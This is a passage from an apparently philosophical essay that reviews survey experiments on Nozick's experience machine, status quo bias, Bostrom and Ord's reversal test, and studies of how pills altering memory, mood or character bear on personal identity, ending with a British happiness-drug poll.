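De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, even if it is completely virtual. The Monaco version gives this at most weak support, because groups of 24 are too small for the comparison. One would expect more students to choose a glamorous real life than an unknown one, and one fewer did. But this could happen by chance even if Monaco were 20 percentage points more attractive.

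*There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) describes a fourth version that De Brigard also ran. He told students only that their real life was not at all like the life they had experienced so far, and 59 per cent chose to stay in the machine. That fits his view, though the change from the first version is small for samples of this size.

None of the versions simply reverses Nozick's offer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the share choosing reality fell to 13 per cent when people imagined already being in the machine, but omits that this was the prison version. People might prefer a pleasant illusion to prison without any bias towards the status quo. The first version avoids this problem, but students who hear nothing about real life may assume that it is about as pleasant as the life they know, whereas Nozick's machine is far more pleasant than real life.

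### Losses that count double

Psychologists have good evidence of status quo bias in everyday decisions. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes a study in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar, at random, for filling out a survey. One would expect about half of them to prefer the other gift, but only about 10 per cent swapped, although they could do so at no cost. In another study, two groups of electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of each group preferred the combination labelled as their current one, and only 6 per cent preferred the other group's.

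Part of the usual explanation is that people mind losing something about twice as much as they enjoy gaining something of equal value. Suppose the machine offers three people extra pleasure worth 5 points, and each puts a different value on contact with reality.

| Value she puts on reality | If she starts in reality | If she starts in the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gains 5, loses nothing: enters | Gains nothing, loses 5 × 2 = 10: stays |
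| 4 | Gains 5, loses 4 × 2 = 8: refuses | Gains 4, loses 10: stays |
| 11 | Gains 5, loses 11 × 2 = 22: refuses | Gains 11, loses 10: leaves |

The second woman stays wherever she starts, as De Brigard would expect. Yet she values reality at 4 points, nearly as much as the extra pleasure. The first woman doesn't value reality at all, so giving it up is a loss of zero for her. Counting that loss double makes no difference, and she enters the machine despite her dislike of losses. So even if people refuse both to enter and to leave, it doesn't follow that they care only about their experiences.

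A defender of hedonism could reply that people also dislike change itself or fear losing their familiar surroundings, so even someone who put no value on reality might refuse to enter the machine. To settle this, researchers had to vary one part of the story at a time.

### A stranger named Boris

In August 2012, Dan Weijers, a philosopher then at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, surveyed four classes of first-year students, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one of seven versions of the experience machine scenario. Weijers reports in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) that 66 of the 79 students who read Nozick's 1974 version, or 84 per cent, preferred reality. The philosophy and marketing students did not differ significantly.

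Weijers also asked the students to explain their choices. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34 per cent of those who chose reality showed imaginative resistance, for example by doubting that the machine would work. Another 10 per cent seemed to imagine horrors that weren't in the scenario, and 9 per cent disliked having to come out every two years. The encyclopedia fairly criticises Weijers for attributing answers such as "the machine seems scary or unnatural" to an overactive imagination, since Nozick himself objected that the machine's world is artificial.

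These doubtful answers are too few to explain the majority. Leaving out the 34 per cent removes about 22 of the 66 students who chose reality, and the other 44 still far outnumber the 13 who chose the machine. If the three groups don't overlap, leaving out all of them removes about 35 and leaves 31 against 13, so 70 per cent still choose reality. This probably excludes too many students, because one who wrote that the machine might break may also have had a better reason that she didn't write down. But Weijers points out that people don't always know why they chose as they did.

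His new version is meant to prevent bad reasons from arising. A stranger named Boris has just learned that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he will not remember choosing. In the scenario, the reader has also tried a machine and knows that it feels real and is vastly more enjoyable than reality. She has to say what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on his family and everyone else.

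About 55 per cent said that he should choose the machine. (Rowland reports a sample of 82 students, but Weijers's notes list 77, and 42 out of 77 matches the reported 54.5 per cent.) The 95 per cent interval runs from about 43 to 65 per cent, so we can't tell whether most students like these would choose the machine, but the share is much higher than the 16 per cent who accepted Nozick's offer.

### What happened to the forty points

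Weijers used two intermediate versions to find out where the increase came from. In one, called Self, he removed several distractions from the story but still asked readers about their own lives. In the other, called Stranger, they chose for somebody else, who had lived only in reality. Weijers later divided up the difference, combining what appear to be results from more than one survey:

| Change to the story | Increase in support for the machine |
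|---|---|
| Removing distractions from Nozick's version | 16 points |
| Choosing for a stranger | 12 points |
| Letting the stranger start half in the machine, half in reality | 12 points |
| Total | 40 points |

Only the last change directly neutralises the status quo, and it has the weakest evidence. The 12 points match the result of a survey that Weijers ran in 2011, in which 75 of 124 students chose the machine for a Boris with a divided past, compared with 45 of 93 for a Boris without one. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. When he repeated the comparison in 2012 with a slightly different story, he found no significant difference (*p* = 0.457). In samples of this size, that p-value probably means a gap of only a few points.

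Choosing for a stranger may also weaken status quo bias, because we wouldn't be giving up our own life. If we count those 12 points too, the bias could account for as many as 24 of the 40. But people may recommend the machine to a stranger for other reasons. They may feel they have no right to ask someone else to make sacrifices for the truth, or they may care less about whether a stranger's friendships are real. So if Ruth would choose the machine for Boris but not for herself, she hasn't necessarily thought more clearly about him than about herself.

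Status quo bias probably affects the answers, but it directly explains less than half of the shift, and perhaps very little of it. Tidying up Nozick's story contributed more than any other single change. After all the changes, about 45 per cent still thought Boris would be better off in reality, although they knew he would enjoy it far less.

### Whether philosophers do better

In 2018, Guido Löhr tested whether philosophers are better than people without training in philosophy at ignoring concerns such as power cuts and lonely relatives when they consider the experience machine. He gave both groups several versions of the thought experiment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the others rejected part of the story or added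 to it. One philosopher wrote "I cannot ignore my husband and son", and another wrote that his girlfriend would be sad.

These answers break Nozick's rules, but they aren't stupid. Someone who can't picture her own good without her husband and son may understand the offer and still be unable to separate her self-interest from her concern for them, as Nozick wants. If a good marriage is part of what makes her life go well, losing it would be bad for her as well as for her husband.

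Textbooks have presented the machine as a refutation of hedonism for decades, so philosophers' answers may partly reflect what many of them learned as students.

### Family and friends

The philosopher Basil Smith objected in 2011 that De Brigard's students had another reason to stay in the machine, because they would lose everyone they had ever known if they left. Nozick's story, by contrast, leaves it unclear how much of their social life people would lose by plugging in. Smith also complained that De Brigard used small samples and said little about how he ran the study.

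Smith ran a survey in two countries, with a more varied group of people. Weijers reports that 71 per cent chose to stay in the machine when leaving meant starting a new life. The figure was 59 per cent in De Brigard's similar version, and Weijers suggests that most of the difference may come from Smith's greater emphasis on having to start afresh. He accepts that concern about relationships may have exaggerated the apparent bias in De Brigard's results, but thinks some bias would remain.

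Weijers later tested the role of relationships directly. He asked 140 Americans, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, about a permanent place in a machine that would give them enhanced versions of their favourite people, and 42 per cent thought accepting would be best for them. He then asked another 101 people to imagine that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own and could never be reached again, in reality or in a machine. Of this second group, 68 per cent thought it best to accept.

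Weijers infers that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable, because the share who stayed out fell from 58 to 32 per cent. That doesn't follow, because the share of people who stay out doesn't measure how much each of them values reality. If everyone valued reality a little less and many had been close to undecided, the share could fall by half.

The second version also makes the real world lonelier and much less pleasant, so a hedonist would expect more people to leave it. If everyone Ruth loves has already accepted the offer, she may also take this as a sign that the machine is worth trying. We can't tell from the result how much of the change comes from losing real relationships and how much from ordinary loneliness.

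Weijers's respondents also rated their own lives. Those interested in virtual reality were more likely to accept the machine, as were those who had felt depressed during the past week. Each step up the depression scale multiplied the odds of staying out by about 0.58, which would lower a 58 per cent chance of staying out to about 44 per cent. Weijers admits that he was "fishing", since he tried many possible predictors without correcting for their number. In the second group, depression no longer predicted the choice. Still, the first result is consistent with people in distress having more to gain.

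In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers asks whether wanting to keep familiar people is a bias. He imagines that everyone else is gone. You can stay in the real town where you grew up, or enter a machine where your relationships seem to continue, and both lives would be equally pleasant. He expects people to choose the machine, and concludes that reality matters less to us than people do. But he had no survey results for this case. People might also choose the machine to avoid an unbearable thought, since it is hard to imagine being the last person on Earth and yet just as happy as before.

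### Two equally happy lives

Rowland objected instead that Boris, in Weijers's experiment, has to give up a great deal of pleasure if he chooses reality. Someone could therefore think that reality is good for Boris and still recommend the machine, because she thinks that so much pleasure is better for him. This would also explain why far more of De Brigard's students stayed in the machine when leaving meant a life in prison than when it meant a life in Monaco.

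To test this, Rowland told 81 people that Boris would be equally happy in either life. Half of his best experiences so far had come from the machine and half from reality, and both new lives would be very different from the readers' own. This time 73 people, or 90 per cent, said he should choose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought it would be safer or more pleasant after all.

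The survey did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a mistake serious enough to undermine the study. Rowland replies that people who thought it made no difference should have ticked the two boxes about equally often. If so, the eight votes for the machine would suggest that at most about 16 of the 81 people were indifferent, and probably only two, because seven of the eight had other reasons. The written explanations seem to support this, since only one of the 73 people who chose reality said that it made no difference.

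But the assumption is doubtful, because even someone who is almost sure that hedonism is true has a reason to choose reality when they lose nothing by it. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) call reality in such a case a "freebie". In *Freebie Problem*, they make this objection to Lin's comparison of two lives that feel identical, and cite Rowland's result in discussing it.

They recommend scenarios in which choosing reality means giving up some pleasure. If Ruth is 95 per cent sure of hedonism, and thinks that reality is worth 10 points if hedonism is false, she should prefer the machine once it offers more than 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points of extra pleasure. So a fairly small difference in happiness would be enough to avoid the problem.

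Weijers and Nicholls suggest asking people to rate two completed lives from 1 to 10, one very happy in a machine and the other slightly happy in reality. This would allow ties, and participants would not have to imagine leaving their own lives. They add that unless the vast majority rate the machine life higher, it is reasonable to believe that hedonism is false. This is a demanding standard for their own side, since hedonism would fail it if anything like the 45 per cent who chose reality for Boris rated the real life higher.

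Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, also thinks that people are weighing gains and losses rather than directly reporting what they find valuable. On this view, the surveys don't contradict each other. About 90 per cent choose reality for Boris when he loses nothing by it, and about 45 per cent still do when he loses most of his enjoyment. The two samples differ, so the comparison is rough. But if most people judged well-being only by pleasure, hardly anyone should have chosen reality for Boris when he would lose so much enjoyment. Stevenson adds that the earlier surveys should have let people say that they didn't know or that the choice was difficult.

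Smith goes further and doubts that surveys can test the experience machine at all, because nobody filling out a form is in the same state of mind as someone who really has to decide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this may be an advantage, since people judge more rationally when they are calm. It may be one if the question is which life would be better. But Smith is still partly right, because we then learn little from these surveys about how many people would actually enter the machine.

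De Brigard (2025) repeats the case against Nozick in *Reality Doesn't Matter*. He now mentions risk aversion as well as status quo bias, and points to the online world Second Life, whose users find meaning in simulated experiences. However, those users know the world is virtual, and they meet other real people there. Their enjoyment shows that a virtual world can be valuable, but it doesn't show that they would be content if every friend in it were secretly a program.

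### A pill instead of a machine

Hindriks and Douven asked whether people object to the machine itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 29 per cent of their respondents accepted a short version of Nozick's offer, while 53 per cent accepted the experience pill. The pill removes the tank and also leaves the taker among her real friends, so we can't tell which change mattered more.

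An experimenter could use two further offers to test whether people mainly dislike strange technology or mainly want to keep their real lives. One would be a pill that puts the taker into a lifelong dream, and the other a machine, worn like a hearing aid, that improves the wearer's mood as they go about their real life. The pill should be more popular if people mainly dislike strange technology, and the machine if they mainly want to keep their real lives.

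The 47 per cent who refused the experience pill would have kept their friends and their work if they had taken it, so contact with reality in Nozick's sense can't explain their refusal. They may have wanted their feelings to fit what was happening around them, or expected side effects and addiction. Refusing lasting pleasure therefore need not have much to do with reality.

Hindriks and Douven also offered a pill that improves a person's overall functioning. This is closer to what Ruth might hope for from a doctor, since she wants to sleep and stop ringing her sister, not to feel wonderful all day. But it is a poor test of hedonism. Nozick could take such a pill to do more in the real world, and a hedonist could take it because doing things well is usually pleasant.

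An offer of nothing but pleasure seems to be much less popular. Kelly Inglis surveyed people about a "universal pure pleasure machine", which is more like Olds's electrode than Nozick's machine because it would give everyone pleasure without any of the adventures in Nozick's library. Only 5.3 per cent endorsed it. But the question was about the future of all humanity, and someone might reject that future while thinking each person in it would be very well off.

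### The reversal test

In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a more general way to detect status quo bias. Under their rule, quoted in the EA Forum's *Reversal test*, people who think that either increasing or reducing some quantity would be bad should explain why the present amount happens to be better than a little more or a little less. If they can't, they have reason to suspect that they are biased.

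Their example was intelligence. Most people who think it would be bad to make everyone cleverer would also think it bad to make everyone less clever, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had exactly the right amount of intelligence.

Ruth could apply the test to her anxiety. If she thinks her life would be worse if she were either slightly calmer or slightly more anxious, she needs to explain why fifty years of chance have brought her to the best level. She may have an answer, because she chose a job that suits an anxious person and has arranged her life around it. Bostrom and Ord accept reasons of this kind, such as the difficulty of adjusting to a change or the risk that it goes wrong. But her answer gives her more reason to keep her fear of cracks than her fear of late trains, which doesn't help her inspect anything.

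Weijers treats De Brigard's scenario, in which people begin inside the machine, as a form of the reversal test, but the EA Forum entry distinguishes the two. De Brigard changed the starting point and kept the same two options, whereas Bostrom and Ord's reversal test keeps the starting point and asks about a change in the opposite direction. The reversal test suits a quantity such as anxiety, which can rise or fall by small amounts. It suits Nozick's machine less well, because the choice isn't about making ordinary life slightly more or less real.

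Bostrom and Ord also devised a double reversal test, which accounts for the drawbacks of switching. Suppose a chemical that will make Ruth more anxious is about to enter her water supply. She takes a daily drug that exactly cancels the effect, so she feels the same as before. A year later the water is clean again. If she keeps taking the drug, she will become calmer than she has ever been, and if she stops, she will stay as she is. If she would rather continue, she should ask why she doesn't start taking it today, when there is no chemical in the water. If she would rather stop, her preference for staying as she is is at least consistent, though not necessarily wise.

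### When it is reasonable to keep what one has

The reversal test assumes that a preference for what already exists needs further justification. The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen rejected this assumption in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). He thought we have a reason to keep a particular valuable thing that exists rather than replace it with something slightly better. We can also value a thing because of its place in our lives. If someone offered Ruth a sister who was 5 per cent kinder, she could keep the one she had without being mistaken about kindness.

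Cohen allowed that a large enough improvement could justify giving up something valuable. But anyone who accepts his view will expect people to turn down some changes that would increase total value. People can sometimes do this without being irrational, whether they start inside or outside the machine, as De Brigard's students seemed to.

Jacob Nebel used a similar idea to defend some cases of status quo bias in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015). He argued that if a person's preferences are rational as long as they fit together properly, we can't plausibly condemn one just because it favours the existing state of affairs. On other theories, some things are worth preferring whatever we happen to want. These theories could include a reason to favour valuable things that already exist, and the preference might then be justified as well as permitted.

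This is a good reply to anyone who thinks finding a preference for the status quo is enough to discredit it. But it protects Nozick's refusers better than De Brigard's. Someone who refuses to enter the machine keeps her actual sister, while a student who refuses to leave it keeps a program that only seemed to be his sister, and it isn't clear what existing valuable thing he has saved. He might care about the life he has experienced and the hopes he formed in it, but his reason to stay is weaker than he thought when he believed she was real. Cohen's view also gives no support to the students who kept their mugs, since one new mug is as good as another and they had owned theirs for only a few minutes.

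Ruth would want to preserve herself as she is now, and none of these experiments made happiness depend on a change of self. Boris forgets that he made a choice, and De Brigard's students would forget a conversation, but nobody tells them that they will wake up with different values or a different character. A person could accept every offer in these surveys and still refuse the identity-changing pill, or refuse every offer because she wants to live in the real world and still take the pill.

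Reversing the offer of that pill would not show whether Ruth was biased, either, since she could refuse both offers out of loyalty to her present values. Weijers's method of asking about a stranger would avoid some of the bias. But a reader who has never met Boris doesn't share his attachments, so she may overlook what he would mind losing.

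## Experiments on pills that change memory, mood or character

Psychologists have also asked people about drugs that would change the taker's memory, mood or character. In some studies, people said whether they would take such a drug, and in others they judged how far someone who had changed would still be the same person. The two answers can differ because people sometimes want to change.

### Traits people would rather leave alone

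In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to enhance their social, emotional and cognitive traits. The participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits that people consider fundamental to who they are, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration.

Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists nineteen traits in the order people ranked them, from most to least fundamental. Kindness came first, followed by empathy. Mood was fourth and relaxation seventh. Memory for events in one's own life was near the bottom, just below concentration, and reflexes were last. If Ruth agreed, she would have more doubts about a pill for her nerves than one for her memory.

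The ranking alone doesn't show that people were protecting their identity. Most of the traits near the top are emotional or social, and most of those near the bottom are abilities, so people may dislike taking drugs to change their feelings. They may also think they need more help with some traits than with others, since someone who considers herself kind enough has no use for a kindness pill, whatever it might do to her identity.

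Two other findings make the identity explanation more likely. Participants mentioned authenticity more often than any other concern. How morally acceptable they found an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it, so moral disapproval probably doesn't explain their reluctance.

Riis and colleagues also varied the advertising. When a tagline presented a drug as enabling the fundamental self instead of enhancing it, people became more interested in enhancing a fundamental trait and stopped preferring drugs for less fundamental ones. For Ruth, an enabling advertisement might present the pill as letting out the calm woman she has always been underneath, and an enhancing one might present it as making her calmer than she has ever been.

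The fact that a slogan can remove the reluctance doesn't show that the reluctance is shallow, because the two slogans mean different things. The first implies that the drug leaves Ruth's real self alone and removes something that was in its way. If she wants to stay who she is, she can reasonably care whether this is true. But a slogan gives her no evidence for it, and since she has been anxious for as long as she can remember, she has little reason to believe there is a calm Ruth underneath.

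### Removing one trait at a time

In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) ran five studies to find out which parts of the mind people think matter most to identity. The first was about Jim, an accountant who has a car accident in 2049 and needs new brain tissue. Each of 148 Americans read one version of his story, then rated the statement that the patient was still Jim from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement).

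The average was 2.3 when Jim thought and acted as before, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 both when he had lost all his memories and when he had lost all his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience. Since 4 was neutral, people on average denied that he was still Jim only when he had lost his conscience.

The second study used pills. Strohminger and Nichols asked 209 Americans to imagine that a pill could permanently remove one trait and affect nothing else. The participants rated 62 traits on a scale from 0 per cent, meaning that the taker would be the same person as before, to 100 per cent, meaning that she would be completely different. Moral traits averaged 61, personality traits 52, desires 40, memories 39 and perception 38. The averages conceal large differences within each group, and some of the single items come close to Ruth's case:

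| What the pill removes | Average change | Nearest thing in Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Traumatic memories | 65.5 | Memories of her worst nights |
| Empathy for the suffering of others | 64.3 | Her concern for her sister |
| Conscientiousness | 61.1 | Her care in looking for cracks |
| Anxiety | 53.8 | Her anxiety |
| Cherished memories of time with parents | 53.4 | Her happier memories of childhood |
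| Wanting to be a doctor | 35.5 | Her wish to inspect bridges |
| Memories of commuting to work | 21.7 | Her memories of driving to bridges |

Anxiety falls in the middle. People thought that losing it would change someone a good deal, but ten of the twelve moral traits scored higher. People disagreed widely about anxiety, with a standard deviation of 28.5 points, so ratings near 25 or 80 were probably common.

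Two of the other studies included something like Ruth's change. In one, people imagined meeting a friend after forty years and rated how much various changes would affect his true self. Becoming laid-back scored 50, compared with 71 for becoming cruel. In the other, people picked which of two traits was more likely to survive reincarnation. They picked being relaxed in 29 per cent of the pairs that included it, and honesty in 89 per cent of its pairs.

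These results fit the ranking by Riis and colleagues fairly well. Mood was near the top of their list, but kindness and empathy ranked higher, and the list contained few moral traits.

A pill that removed only Ruth's distress should make her seem noticeably changed but still largely herself. If it also made her careless with bridges or indifferent to her sister, people would probably see a bigger change. They would apparently care much less if she lost the wish to inspect bridges, though Ruth might consider that the greater loss. But the wish that participants rated, to be a doctor, had no decades of work behind it.

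The high score for traumatic memories is more surprising. Strohminger and Nichols think memories matter to identity when they are important to someone's relationships, which explains why memories of parents scored so much higher than memories of commuting. It also fits the finding that losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69 and celebrities only 19, although the mental ability is the same. But it is less clear why losing traumatic memories should change someone more than losing cherished memories of her parents.

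One possible explanation is that people didn't accept that the pill would affect nothing else. They may have supposed that a woman who forgot an assault would also stop being afraid of strangers, and then rated that change in her character. A participant in the study of Jim reasoned this way, writing that without his memories he would have a different character and so be a different person. The score for anxiety may also be too high, if people assumed that a calm person would be less careful.

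### Changes for better and for worse

The pill that produced the biggest change, with a score of 73.6, was one that would remove psychopathy. Most people would call that an improvement, but when people say that someone is no longer himself, they usually seem to be complaining. The best-known example is Phineas Gage, an American railway worker who survived an iron rod through his skull in 1848. Friends who had known him as mild-mannered and responsible found him impulsive and foul-tempered afterwards, and said he was "no longer Gage".

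*Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect* (Tobia, 2015) tested whether people would still say that Phineas Gage had become a different person if his accident had made him nicer. Some of the 140 participants read about an extremely kind Phineas who became extremely cruel, and the rest read about an extremely cruel Phineas who became extremely kind. They then rated their view on a scale from 1, meaning that one person had changed, to 7, meaning that Phineas had died and a different person now existed. The average was 3.26 when he became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind.

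Tobia found the same pattern with one of Parfit's examples. A young Russian socialist, due to inherit large estates, signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. He makes his wife promise never to let him revoke it, and asks her to think of him as no longer existing if he loses his ideals. Years later he asks her to revoke it. Participants were more inclined to call the older man a different person in this version than in one where the young man wanted to keep the land and the older man wanted to give it away (3.63 against 2.85).

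People probably don't judge becoming cruel differently from becoming kind just because most people are fairly kind, which would make becoming cruel seem the bigger or stranger change. In the study of the old friend, Strohminger and Nichols found that the rarer people thought a change was, the less they thought it affected his true self.

Tobia says that philosophers must either treat reactions to cases like Gage's as poor evidence about identity, because the direction of a change has nothing to do with identity, or accept that direction matters and that most theories of identity are missing something. Accepting that direction matters has odd results, which Tobia illustrates with the novel *Flowers for Algernon*. An operation makes Charlie, a mentally disabled man, highly intelligent, but he later declines. Readers tend to think that Charlie survives the improvement but not the decline, although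 he is much the same at the end as at the beginning.

Suppose Ruth takes a daily version of her pill for a year and becomes calm, then stops and becomes anxious again. If calm is an improvement, she survives the first change. If the return of her anxiety counts as a serious decline, the anxious woman is a different person from the Ruth who started the treatment. But she has the same temperament, the same sister and an extra year of memories, so surely she is numerically the same person.

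### Addiction

Relatives of addicts often say that the addict has become a different person. *Addiction, identity, morality* (Earp, Skorburg and colleagues, 2018) reports six studies, with 3,620 American participants, designed to find out why.

In the first experiment, people read that a man named Jim had either become addicted to drugs or recovered from addiction. They rated how different he was on a scale of 0 to 100, giving him 74 after becoming addicted and 65 after recovering. But this 9-point gap disappeared when the researchers used the same stories again, and in an exact repeat it was only about 4 points, small enough to be due to chance.

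Those stories described craving and withdrawal but hardly mentioned Jim's character. The difference was clearer once the researchers added details about how reliable and responsible someone had been before and after. In the fourth study, 1,178 people read about one of five characters who started or stopped taking either a medicine or a recreational drug:

| What happened | How different the person seemed | Distance from his or her true self |
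|---|---|---|
| Started a medicine and became a better person | 64 | 38 |
| Stopped a recreational drug and became a better person | 68 | 27 |
| Stopped a medicine and became a worse person | 73 | 64 |
| Started a recreational drug and became a worse person | 77 | 81 |

People thought a patient who came off his medicine and became unreliable had changed more than one who started taking it and improved. So they don't think drugs in themselves make someone less himself. Earp and colleagues say this is because we assume other people are good deep down, which makes an improvement seem to bring someone closer to who he really is.

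Their later studies gave less consistent results. In the fifth, Jim took a drug that made him either a good or a bad person. When the drug was illegal, he seemed more different if he became bad (77) than if he became good (68). When it was a medicine, the two scores were almost the same (76 and 75). Earp and colleagues suspect that this second result was due to chance, but it may still matter here because Ruth's pill is more like a prescribed medicine than an illegal drug.

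The sixth study tested whether it matters that someone wants to change. The idea comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between an addict who is happy to want his drug and one who wishes he didn't. All 636 participants read that a medicine had changed Jim's character, but in some versions he had wanted to become that sort of person and in others he hadn't. When he had wanted the change, participants rated how different he seemed at about 76 points, whether he became better or worse. When he hadn't, they gave 77 points if he became better and 83 if he became worse.

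This result applies differently to Ruth depending on what she decides. If she takes the pill because she wants to be calm, people may not see her as any more changed if it makes her a worse person. If she is inclined to refuse, the change is one she doesn't want, and whether it would be for the worse seems to matter more.

### "It would be a worse me"

Someone who refuses a pill by saying "it wouldn't be me" may partly mean that it would be a worse version of her, but that is only part of what she means. In Tobia's first study, the ratings for becoming cruel and becoming kind differed by 0.65 points, about 11 per cent of the length of his scale. In the studies by Earp and colleagues that described Jim's character, the gap ranged from nothing to about 11 points out of 100, and every change scored above 60 in either direction. *Investigating the Moral Self* cites work by Prinz and Nichols,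 who found that moral change in either direction disrupts identity more than memory loss does.

The same summary reports that people with more psychopathic traits give morality less extra weight when they judge identity, and sometimes no extra weight. This suggests that people tend to treat whatever they value as essential. If so, when Ruth says she wouldn't be herself if she stopped caring about bridges, she may really be telling us how much she cares about them.

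This may be a good reason to refuse, but it belongs to the argument from present values. Ruth shouldn't count it twice, once as the loss of something she values and again as a threat to her existence.

She could try to separate the two by imagining a pill that made her calm and more patient with her sister, but left her as careful with bridges as she is now. If she still felt that the calm woman would be someone else, she was objecting to the change itself; otherwise, she was mainly objecting to a decline.

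Ruth and her sister may also disagree about whether the calm woman is still Ruth simply because they disagree about whether the change is an improvement. After thirty years of phone calls about trains, her sister might well welcome the change and say that Ruth is finally herself.

### The memory of an assault

Most participants in these studies were judging somebody else, and the young people who considered enhancing themselves were healthy. Newman, Berkowitz and colleagues (2011), in *Attitudes about memory dampening drugs depend on context and country*, asked Americans and New Zealanders to imagine being assaulted, either while serving on a peacekeeping mission or while walking home from their job as a restaurant manager. Participants then said whether they should receive a drug that would dampen the memory, and whether they would want to take it.

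On the whole, they were against it. The Americans who imagined being soldiers were more in favour of having access to the drug than those who imagined being civilians.

Researchers have tested propranolol, a beta-blocker, more than any other drug for this purpose. According to *Erasing traumatic memories*, taking it within a few hours of a bad experience can reduce the memory's emotional force without affecting what the person knows about the event, though researchers haven't settled how well it works. *Memory Modification and Authenticity* distinguishes dampening a memory this way from erasing it or replacing part of it.

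Dampening preserves the memories that connect a person to her past, so a fear of losing psychological continuity doesn't explain the negative answers well. The drug is more like Menand's grief pill, which removes the pain and keeps the knowledge. Someone might still worry about her narrative identity, because an event that would have been a turning point in her life might become just something that happened to her. But she might also have more ordinary worries about side effects, whether the drug works, or how convincing she would be in court if she described the attack calmly.

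Identity alone also does not easily explain the difference between soldiers and civilians. The participant is the victim in both stories, so her identity should be equally at risk. The Americans may have thought that a country owes its soldiers any treatment that might help, or that a soldier has to be fit to go back to work. Either would be a reason to make the drug available, but not a reason to want it. Riis and colleagues found the same distinction between legalising an enhancement and taking it.

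### How literally to take "a different person"

The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom have criticised much of this research for confusing identity with similarity. When a mother says that her son isn't the same person since he started taking drugs, she means that he has changed a great deal, not that he has ceased to exist and been replaced by someone else.

Earp and colleagues accept much of this. They point out that one of the statements they used, "Jim is now pretty different from what he used to be all about", makes sense only if Jim is still there. But they think people may mean something more than "very changed". Someone can have a science degree and publish papers but, in another sense, not be a true scientist because she ignores evidence. In the same way, Jim could be the same man as before but no longer truly Jim. Knobe returns to Tobia's story of Phineas in connection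 with this idea in *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*.

The wording of the questions seems to matter a lot. Tobia asked the literal question most clearly, since Bart says outright that Phineas has died. Even when an extremely kind man became extremely cruel, the average answer stayed on Art's side of the midpoint. Earp and colleagues used looser questions and got averages well above the midpoint for what look like milder changes. The stories differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many people who call someone "a different person" would not agree that the original person is dead.

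Tobia's Russian story also includes a practical disagreement. Art thinks the older man can release his wife from her promise, and Bart thinks he can't, because she made it to someone else. On average, participants again sided with Art. *The Moral Self and Moral Duties* likewise responds to Starmans and Bloom by looking at moral duties. This approach is sensible because people's views about promises and debts may show whether they literally believe that someone no longer exists.

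These studies therefore give little support to the replacement argument, which requires the woman who wakes up after the pill to be numerically someone else. People on average don't believe this even about a kind man who becomes cruel. *Moral Enhancement Can Kill* takes the results of Strohminger and Nichols more seriously as evidence about survival. But anyone who reads their ratings literally has to accept that losing psychopathy threatens a person's survival more than losing any other trait they list.

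In 2019, Wong and Feldman reported that they had replicated the finding about morality, and *One—But Not the Same* notes that research on identity has often found that value judgements affect people's answers. Herbert's *Who Are You?* describes a study in which relatives of people with dementia, mostly spouses or partners, answered questions such as whether the patient now seemed like a stranger. The patients seemed to lose their identity mainly when the disease damaged their moral character, and memory loss had no measurable effect.

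The relatives in that study knew the patients well, but they were judging someone else. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that people may judge their own case differently. If you lost all your memories tomorrow, you might feel lost while your friends found you much the same. A husband has good reason to care more about whether his wife is still kind than about whether she remembers their holidays. Ruth wants to know whether she will be the one who feels the relief, and for that her memories may matter more to her than to anyone else.

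A high rating also doesn't show whether people would refuse the pill. Strohminger and Nichols asked how much each pill would change someone, not whether anyone should take it, and presumably few people would advise a psychopath to stay as he is. Riis and colleagues did ask about willingness, but their participants were healthy and had no pressing need for the drugs, whereas Ruth would give up her chance of a good night's sleep by refusing.

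## Surveys: the public, philosophers and people who live with the condition

Other surveys have put similar offers to the general public, philosophers and people with bipolar disorder. People with this condition have periods of depression and periods of elation and restlessness, called mania or, when milder, hypomania. Most of the public turn down a drug for happiness. In the larger surveys of people with bipolar disorder, most would get rid of the condition, but a substantial minority would keep it, some for its pleasures and some because they regard it as part of who they are.

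### A happiness drug over the counter

In October 2005 the polling company GfK NOP telephoned 1,001 people in Britain for a BBC series on happiness. *Britain's happiness in decline* (Easton, 2006) reported that 72 per cent would refuse a legal drug that made them happy and had no side effects, while 26 per cent would take it. The Independent concluded that people aren't interested in artificial happiness.

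The World Database of Happiness records the full question, which described something much more limited than Nozick's machine or Ruth's pill. The drug would be sold over the counter, and the interviewer asked whether there would be "occasions when you would take it", so even someone who expected to use it once a year should have said yes. More than half the sample said "definitely not". An occasional dose would not change a person's memories, values or character, so fear of becoming someone else probably explains little of this refusal. But some people may have pictured a party drug, and they might have answered differently if offered lasting happiness.

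| Would there be occasions when you would take it? | People | Average satisfaction with life, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely not | 527 | 7.7 |
| Probably not | 194 | 7.3 |
| Probably | 145 | 7.0 |
| Definitely | 117 | 6.2 |

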